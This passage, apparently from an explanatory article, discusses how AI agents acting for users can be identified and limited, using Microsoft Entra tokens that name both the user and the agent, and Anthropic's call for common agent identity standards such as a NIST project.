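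Anthropic suspects the answer will be a blend, and Microsoft's Entra already supports something similar. Entra can issue an access token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the "actor", the one making the request. If Maria may read and delete invoices but has allowed the agent only to read them, a request with this token can read invoices but cannot delete them. The service can also record both names.

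This seems to be the best model for an agent that works for one person at a time. An agent that runs on its own schedule, with no particular person behind each request, probably needs its own account. In both cases, the agent's permissions matter more than whose account it uses. An agent with its own account and access to every file is more dangerous than one that acts as Maria with a read-only token.

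A blend works only if the service recognises both identities. Entra's agent identities work only within the organisation that created them, so Maria's employer can't use one to sign its agent in to a supplier's website. Anthropic calls for common identity standards across companies and points to a project on AI agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards agency. Until suppliers adopt such a standard, their websites will mostly treat the agent as Maria or as a bot.
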